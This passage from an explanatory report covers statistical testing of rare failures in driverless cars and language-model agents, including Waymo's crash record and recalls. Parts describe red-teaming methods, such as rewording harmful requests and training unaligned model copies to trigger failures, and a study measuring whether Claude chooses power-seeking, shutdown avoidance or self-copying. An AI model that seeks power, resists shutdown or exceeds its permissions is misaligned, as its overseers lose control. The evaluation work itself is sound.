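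*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that RAND's calculation and similar ones assume a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a different method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters little for cars that are 20% safer, where the company expects about 99 deaths, but it matters for much safer cars. For cars that are 80% safer, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles, which can't be right, because even a record with no deaths has to cover 275 million miles. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

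The death rate for human drivers is also uncertain and keeps changing. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a company that spends a decade test-driving its cars may be comparing them with an outdated figure.

### Why life-critical software can't earn its certificate by running

Aviation has stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system whose chance of failure must be below one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

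Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut, in which engineers repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement so far. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the flight target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of operation. Finding the rarest faults takes nearly all the testing time, even if engineers remove the common ones quickly.

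Faster testing helps some systems more than others. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so engineers can hardly test it faster than it runs in use. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take 1.3 years. The shop can speed up testing of its refund agent by running many copies in parallel against scripted customers. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. The shop would probably have a language model read its 30,000 transcripts. If that model detected 80% of leaks, the limit after a clean test would be 3.75/n, not 3/n.

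Their argument concerns extreme targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, counters that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". One leak in 10,000 conversations is modest by flight-control standards, and the shop could feasibly test for it if the calculation's assumptions held.

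### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that every run is an independent draw from the situations the agent will meet in use. For example, an agent might give out a customer's address only when someone claims to be the customer's spouse. If no scripted customer makes that claim, even a million clean runs provide no evidence about this danger. The report later discusses how closely tests resemble real use.

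Failures also come in clusters. The shop's engineers might run each of their 200 test cases 150 times and count 30,000 runs. But if 1% of real claims contain some wording that always triggers a leak, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 cases contains it, and repeating the cases doesn't reduce that chance. For failures that depend on the wording, n is 200 and the upper limit is 1.5%. An n of 30,000 applies only to failures that occur at random across runs of the same case.

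The wording of a request can greatly affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models they were testing. One request had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. With its most dangerous rewording, the chance was 45%.

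Self-driving cars have a similar problem because a whole fleet runs the same software. If that software handles wet snow badly, the first snowfall may cause several crashes in one day after millions of miles without a crash.

Updates add to the difficulty because the earlier runs tested a different agent. If the shop handles 3,000 conversations a month and changes the agent every month, it never has more than 3,000 runs of the current version, and strictly speaking it can't show a leak rate below 1 in 1,000. Engineers can sometimes reasonably treat most of the old evidence as valid after a small change, but this relies on their understanding of the change, and the effects of changing a language model's instructions are hard to foresee. Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code was a single added instruction, and the company tested it for weeks without noticing the harm.

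### Testing dangerous moments more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous situations more common in the test than in real life, then correcting the result for the difference. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 comes from an impostor, and the agent gives a tenth of impostors the address they want. The overall leak rate is 1 in 10,000. If engineers use impostors in half of their test conversations, about one test in 20 produces a leak. Impostors are 500 times as common in the test as in real life, so each leak counts as 1/500 of a leak. The estimate is therefore 1/20 × 1/500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. The engineers need about 400 conversations to see 20 leaks, compared with 200,000 in an ordinary test.

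If situation x has probability p(x) in real life and q(x) in testing, a failure in x gets a weight of p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

The estimate depends on knowing p(x). If impostors really make up 1 in 100 conversations, the true leak rate is ten times the estimate. A single unexpected leak can also distort the estimate. Ordinary customers are half as common in the test as in real life, so a leak to one of them counts double. In a test of 1,000 conversations, one such leak would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, twenty times the rate the engineers were trying to measure.

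*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) used importance sampling to test driverless cars in simulated traffic. The surrounding cars normally behave like human drivers in recorded data, but at selected moments a trained program makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, more often than people would. Nearly all driving is uneventful and gives this program nothing to learn from, so the researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. In one experiment, this "dense" training discarded 99.3% of the time steps.

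On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives of 400 metres in ordinary traffic, but an average of only 91,000 with the trained traffic. The car crashed in about one in 300 of these harder drives, compared with one in 6 million ordinary ones, but the two estimates of the crash rate agreed after weighting. Feng and colleagues then drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

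These estimates are only as good as the model of ordinary traffic that supplies p(x). The study varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but not, for example, the weather, so it can't measure how often fog would cause a crash.

### Rare outputs of language models

For a language model, the rare event may be an unlucky series of randomly sampled tokens in reply to an ordinary message. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions. When the model always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

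To measure such probabilities with fewer samples, they altered the model's internal activations so that it refused less often. They then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They checked the results against only 10,000 ordinary samples per question. At that probability, 10,000 samples would contain one harmful answer on average, so the comparison is rough for the rarest events. They also used a language model to classify answers as harmful, and it can make mistakes.

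*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of much rarer events by training a copy of the model to fail more often. The failure is too rare to learn from, so the training rewards a related quantity that the software can measure on every run. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the training could reward any increase in the probability of a delete command. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, because extreme weights on its runs would make the estimate unstable.

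They tested this on events whose true probability they could calculate another way, such as a particular token appearing in a 50-token text. With GPT-2 Small, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of repeated estimates, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Including the computation used to train the copy, the saving was about 950-fold. For common events, training the copy took more computation than it saved. When the event was three ordinary words appearing in a given order, which had a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

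The method's most serious weakness is that the copy may learn only some of the routes to a failure. The estimate will then usually be too low, and you can't tell from the samples what is missing. The weights also become less stable in long runs, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the copy's probabilities differ from the original's by 1% in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000.

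Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they don't need to train a second one. They periodically shift effort towards unfinished outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event, based on the model's internal activations. In the refund example, if a run had already opened the wrong customer's record, the engineers could continue it ten times and count each continuation as a tenth of a run. This method also works only if the warning signs appear before the failure.

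Yang and colleagues developed their method with agents in mind but tested it on text from two models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues tested single replies and suggested extending the method to conversations by simulating the user. A shop would also need to simulate its tools and have access to the model's weights, which providers of closed models don't share.

### Searching for failures

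Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) connects the system to a simulator and uses reinforcement learning to choose what happens at each step. The learning program earns a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the events leading to it are likely. For the refund agent, the program could play the customer and try different stories, losing points for messages that no real customer would send. The method doesn't require access to the agent's internals, so it also suits closed models.

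Lee used the method to find likely near-collisions in simulations of a prototype system that keeps aircraft apart. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues searched for inconsistencies in the routes that flight software predicts. They found more failures, and likelier ones, than their baseline methods did. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the approach to driverless cars and found that deep reinforcement learning uncovered likelier failures than an older search method.

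A search of this kind doesn't measure how often the system fails. It may find one likely route to a leak and miss fifty less likely ones that together matter more. If it finds nothing, the agent may be safe or the search may have been poor. But the search can make better use of evidence after an update. Lee's differential version looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, so the shop could search for conversations that the old agent handled correctly and the new one mishandles.

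### Counting minor events instead

Minor events happen more often than serious ones, so measuring their rate takes less testing. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a company needs less than a hundredth as many miles without a crash to show that crashes are rare as it needs without a death to show that deaths are rare. Driverless fleets have since driven far enough to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, and the next section examines these comparisons.

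Kalra and Paddock warn that the figures for human drivers are incomplete. One study they cite suggests that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. A driverless fleet that reports every crash, however minor, will therefore look less safe relative to human drivers than it really is.

Minor events must also have a stable relation to serious ones. In the 2013 figures, there was about one death for every 170 reported crashes, but a driverless car could have a different ratio. It might avoid most low-speed bumps, which would improve its crash rate, while still failing to recognise a person lying in the road. For the refund agent, small payment errors would be a poor proxy for leaked addresses because the two have different causes. A better proxy would be how often the agent opens the wrong customer's record, since it has to do this before it can leak that customer's address.

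### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Even if a test produces no failures, some cases come closer to failing than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures among far more queries than they test. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it into a score:

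ψ = −ln(−ln p)

According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls in a nearly straight line as that score rises through the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest query in every 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in every 1,000 has one of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a failure probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no failures.

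The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on Claude models with queries that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of this kind, forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which the researchers could calculate directly. Estimating the probability of getting any harmful answer requires repeated sampling, which takes much more computation.

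They also tested choices that an agent might face, using 100,000 sets of instructions they wrote for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. On questions where the misaligned answer was never the more likely one in the test set, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The advantage is small, and a model may answer such a question differently from how it would act with real tools.

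A forecast that uses only ten scores is sensitive to which queries were in the test. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many queries, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries. Angell and colleagues later made similar forecasts from their own estimates, using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the group they predicted was only about twice as large as the group they used and probably contained rewordings of the same requests.

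Both sets of forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. But a customer who learns which story gets a refund or an address will use it again, and the shop can't tell from its old conversations how often that will happen.

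## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Driverless taxis have the longest public record of any autonomous agent working among people who never agreed to take part, such as cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020 and publishes its mileage and crashes. Its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But they have also made the same mistakes across a whole fleet, such as driving past stopped school buses, and these mistakes hardly show up in injury statistics.

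### 271 million miles

Waymo reports on its safety data hub that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the crashes on those miles with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
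|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals depend on the number of crashes. Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, 80 airbag crashes and 3 serious ones, compared with 1,024, 437 and 58 for human drivers. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, but not for errors in the estimate for human drivers.

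An early comparison by Kusano and colleagues, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo's mileage has since grown 38-fold, and the reduction has barely changed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Both Kusano studies were peer-reviewed, though Waymo's own researchers led them.

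The improvement varies greatly by type of crash. In the latest data, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 rear-end crashes, when human drivers would have had 169. The data hub includes crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include those in which a person drove into a Waymo.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* checks this pattern by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. The comparison doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that reports crashes. Intersection crashes make up a smaller share of the total for driverless cars, as expected if they fall by more than crashes in general. The method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

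### Building the human benchmark

A fair comparison requires estimating how many crashes human drivers would have had if they had driven Waymo's miles. Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes and state estimates of miles driven. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, in the counties where it operates. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles.

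Streets within a county also differ in risk, and a taxi company drives more in busy districts. The researchers therefore weight each part of a county in the human crash rate by its share of Waymo's mileage. The resulting benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading in both cities.

The researchers adjust for unreported crashes by dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68, because a federal estimate says 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% comes from national data, and the true share may vary by city. The researchers don't make this correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so they probably understate Waymo's advantage on those measures.

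The comparison also depends on whether a researcher counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles. If a Waymo travels 100 miles and hits a vehicle outside the fleet, that is one crash in 100 fleet miles. Comparing crashes would make the Waymo look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, although each driver had one collision in 100 miles. The benchmark therefore counts crashed vehicles. For the United States in 2022, this gives 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 1.9 crashes.

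Finally, crash rates depend on how small a bump counts as a crash. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports that don't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers rarely report contact this light. Waymo used to publish a comparison that included minor damage, but dropped it after federal reporting rules changed (Waymo, 2025). No data on human drivers match the new rules, under which an operator has to report even damage under $1,000 if its driverless car scratches another car, but usually doesn't if the other car does the scratching.

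### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It took the crash reports that all the companies had filed and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes. It then judged from each description whether an ordinary driver would have told the police, and found that 22% of the crashes met this standard. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human, over about 50 million miles.

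That is 68% fewer than for human drivers. With only 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone spans reductions of about 59% to 75%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The two analyses share some data, because only Waymo knows its mileage and IIHS had to use the company's figures. But they selected the crashes differently, so their agreement is good evidence that the result isn't due to Waymo's choices about what to count.

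The results are less consistent across cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The smaller reduction in San Francisco may be partly because Californian police records miss many crashes without injuries, as Waymo had noted a year earlier. This would make human drivers look safer than they are. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Los Angeles is in California too.

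The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the years studied, whereas 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on them. The cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are present to be hurt. Waymo concedes that empty cars account for part of the benefit, but replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in a crash and that airbags open whether or not the car has passengers. Crashes that opened airbags fell by as much as injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain little of the difference.

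A harder objection is that the benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating the average is a modest goal for a machine. Waymo answers that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo's advantage over the average is so large that careful drivers could match its rate only if careless ones accounted for roughly four-fifths of injury crashes while driving a small share of the miles. That seems unlikely, but a smaller advantage could easily disappear in a comparison with careful drivers.

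Another possible explanation is that Waymo's cars are newer and have better safety equipment. An insurance study of 25 million miles, described on the data hub, tested this. Injury claims were 92% lower for Waymo than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for those built from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

These results don't apply to other companies. IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any of them because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Mileage was available for the early years in San Francisco, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo crashed less often per mile there than human ride-hail drivers, while its competitor Cruise crashed considerably more often. Both companies had driven only about a million miles or less without a human driver.

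### Too few miles to compare deaths

Waymo doesn't yet compare its death rate with that of human drivers, because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful result. Kalra and Paddock calculate that even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 275 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That is slightly more than Waymo has driven. Their figure uses the national death rate, which includes rural roads and freeways, so it's a rough guide to city streets.

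For now, deaths are counted in the "serious injury or worse" category, where the reduction is large. A fleet with 95% fewer of these crashes probably also has fewer fatal ones than human drivers. But the category contains only three Waymo crashes, and it could hide an unusual pattern in which serious crashes are rare but more often deadly. Waymo researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the study covers only the ways in which humans cause fatal crashes, and the software may cause them in other ways.

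### Driving off past a school bus

In the United States, drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this. The Austin school district had videos of 20 illegal passes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its arm. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety.) A car that brakes correctly and then leaves early would pass a test that checks only whether it stops.

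The fault in Waymo's software probably arrived with an update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software from the August 20, 2025 release until the November 5 release. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a news report about one of the incidents. Waymo had the new software in every car by November 17, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

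Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. On December 5, Waymo announced a voluntary recall. The cars already had the new software, so the recall formally recorded the defect and no cars had to return to a workshop. Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task. It had no reports of injuries.

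Eleven months later, on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into the remedy because most of the reported incidents had happened after November 17, 2025. The query covered 2,895 vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* gives these details.

This shows that the update didn't end the problem, but the update may still have reduced it. About 80% of the time between the August release and the query came after the remedy date. If the cars had passed stopped buses at a constant rate throughout, about 80% of the incidents would have come after that date too, or more if the fleet was growing. So if only a bare majority did, the update could still have made a large improvement. To find out, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update. Supporting Waymo's claim that its cars outperform human drivers would require the same figure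 for people.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, so they should stop, wait their turn and go. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes sends a human assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

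The cars coped at first. As the power cut lasted into the evening, more of them reached dark intersections and more sent requests, according to testimony by Waymo's Chinmay Jain in The Voice of San Francisco. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the requests arrived faster than people could answer them.

A queue like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars wait only briefly. If requests double to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes for an answer, long enough to block the road.

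Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some waiting robotaxis were blocking others, so someone had to free particular cars first. It suggested this may be difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes them as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car can stop several times, so the number of cars was probably lower. At least 63 times, somebody had to move a car by hand. The authority also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one at the substation where the power cut had started.

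Waymo eventually suspended its service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then changed the software to give every car information about regional power cuts, so the cars would cross dark intersections with fewer checks. This addresses the shortage of assistants but adds risk at each intersection. Waymo hasn't shown how large that risk is. In January it gave state regulators no figures for the stalled cars, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

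When a single car is uncertain how to proceed, stopping and requesting help is sensible. The trouble came when hundreds of cars did so at once for the same reason. The safety engineer Philip Koopman said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." None of the rates above include delayed ambulances, because a delay isn't a crash.

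### Closed lanes and police hand signals

Waymo had new trouble when it expanded onto freeways, where it had little experience. In June 2026 it recalled thousands of cars after several had driven past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

The problem returned in the autumn. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three Waymo cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. In November it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs the traffic. The Machine Record describes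 these events in *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still working on a remedy.

The other fault was that cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the recall at 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's entire fleet, while another report puts it at 3,871.

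School buses, dark traffic lights, closed lanes and police officers all require a driver to notice that the usual rules of the road are temporarily suspended and to follow different ones. These situations are rare per mile driven, so a car can handle them badly and still have an excellent crash rate.

### One program in every car

Human drivers make mistakes too, but mostly different ones at different times. Suppose 3,000 drivers meet an unfamiliar kind of road sign, and each independently has a 1% chance of misreading it. About 30 will misread it, and rarely fewer than 20 or more than 40. Now suppose 3,000 cars run the same program, and there is a 1% chance that it can't read this kind of sign. The expected number of mistakes is still 30, but the actual number is either zero or 3,000.

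Real cars fall between these extremes, because the light, the angle and the traffic differ between encounters. Recall documents nevertheless treat the software as a single defective part. When Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 after some had hit gates and chains, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) reported that 100% of them had the defect.

When engineers fix a fault, they can fix it in every car, whereas human drivers each have to learn from their own mistakes. Waymo updated its whole fleet within twelve days of the November 2025 release. But an update can also introduce a fault across the whole fleet, as the August release appears to have done.

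It also limits what we can conclude from past mileage. The confidence intervals in the first table assume that crashes happen independently, and Waymo combines the mileage of many software versions because each version has too few miles to be judged separately. The combined record is strong evidence that the company has generally released safe software, but weaker evidence that its latest version is safe.

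### What Cruise left out

An operator can correct a shared fault only if someone finds it, and the authorities depend largely on the operator to report it. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was supposed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact, so it pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

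Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and said the company had shown it video only up to the first stop. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video for officials but had connection problems, and that they hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud.

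A human driver had caused the accident, and few drivers of any kind could have avoided the second impact. The missing part was the most important because every Cruise car on the road had software that might pull over with a person trapped underneath. In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of them to change how they respond after a collision. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in 2024 for its incomplete reports, and Cruise admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

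### Crash reports and safety cases

The reports that Cruise failed to complete fall under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. NHTSA amended the order in June 2025 to require fewer reports with less detail. For example, it removed the field for the crash's zip code, then restored it in September. The data for Waymo's figures up to June 2026 still came from reports made under the order.

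NHTSA intended the order mainly for finding defects, and it is poorly suited to measuring safety. Companies must report their crashes but not their miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate unless a company volunteers its mileage. IIHS wants a national system that collects both, and warns that its own method of reading each crash description by hand won't keep up as fleets grow. The order also applies only to crashes, so it didn't cover most of the events during San Francisco's power cut or the passing of school buses.

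Crash reports are written after the harm has happened, but a developer can write a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case should cover for a vehicle without a human driver. To follow it, the developer has to list the hazards, explain why each is under control, have independent assessors examine the argument, and update it with evidence from the road. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests, and it is voluntary in the United States. Waymo prepares its own safety case and later checks it against its crash data.

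A safety case for the San Francisco fleet would have needed a claim such as "assistants can answer requests in time", with evidence that this holds when a third of the city loses power. Writing down the claim gives an assessor something specific to challenge. The method's weakness is that the developer writes the argument and may not think of the power cut.

The United Nations regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, also relies on a safety case, along with audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and reports from vehicles in use. Member countries have six months to object before the regulation takes effect, so it should begin to apply around the start of 2027. It will bind only the countries that adopt it. The United States uses a different system, in which manufacturers certify their own cars.

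Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires the government to set principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. It also makes it a crime for that company to withhold or falsify safety information, which would cover conduct like Cruise's. Most of the Act still depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it planned to start pilot services in spring 2026 and have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

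The British standard is stricter than the comparison Waymo publishes, because careful and competent drivers don't drive drunk or look at their phones. It also covers more than crashes. A careful driver who stops for a school bus waits until the children have crossed, even though leaving early would often hurt nobody.

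## Do tests before release predict how agents behave in real work?

Waymo's August 2025 software apparently made its cars leave stopped school buses too early, and whatever tests the company ran beforehand didn't prevent this. The refund agent could likewise pass every test and then fail with real customers. Only a few studies compare how the same agents, or closely related ones, do in tests and in real work. They suggest tests separate strong agents from weak ones fairly well. But tests often overstate how useful an agent will be, and they miss failures that depend on how people or other agents respond to it.

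### From written cases to real customers

A company can test an agent in a series of increasingly realistic settings. For the refund agent, they would differ as follows.

| Test | Where the cases come from | Does the customer react to the agent? | Do its actions take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | The engineers | No, or from a script | No |
| Simulated customers | The engineers or a model | Yes, but a model plays the customer | Only in a copy |
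| Replay of old claims | Past customers | No | No |
| Shadow running | Today's customers | No | No |
| Release to a few customers | Today's customers | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised field trial | Today's customers | Yes | Yes, unless staff step in |

The shop's 200 written cases need few resources to run and have known answers. They stay the same, so they are good for comparing two versions of the agent. The engineers can also make tools fail on purpose to see how the agent responds. But the cases contain only situations the engineers thought of.

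Some tests use another language model to simulate a customer, such as one with a cracked kettle. The model can answer questions, act annoyed or change its story, so engineers can see how a whole conversation develops. But it may behave differently from real people. For example, it may politely give up after one refusal, when a real customer would try five more times.

Engineers can test the agent on the shop's real mix of problems by replaying last year's claims, including the gift-card claims that arrive every January. The agent's decisions are then graded against what employees decided at the time, including their mistakes. If the agent asks a question that the employee didn't ask, the old conversation contains no reply.

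In shadow running, the agent receives today's claims and reads the live databases, but the scaffold blocks its payments and messages while an employee handles the customer. Suppose the two disagree on 60 of 1,000 claims. A supervisor reviews those 60 and finds that the agent was wrong on 35 and the employee on 25. The agent may have made more than 35 mistakes, because the supervisor never sees claims on which both made the same mistake. She also can't tell how the customers would have responded to the agent's messages.

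The shop could then let the agent handle a random 5% of its 1,000 daily conversations. It would need six days to collect the 300 leak-free conversations that show a leak rate below 1%. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the first leak would take 20 days to appear on average. A small release also can't reveal problems that arise only at scale, such as the backlog of requests that stranded Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

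In a supervised field trial, the agent does the whole job while people watch and can intervene. This is the best way to find problems nobody thought to test for. But a trial is usually a single run, and when people intervene, they can't see what would have happened otherwise.

### What companies actually do

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Their main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were in regular use or in a pilot.

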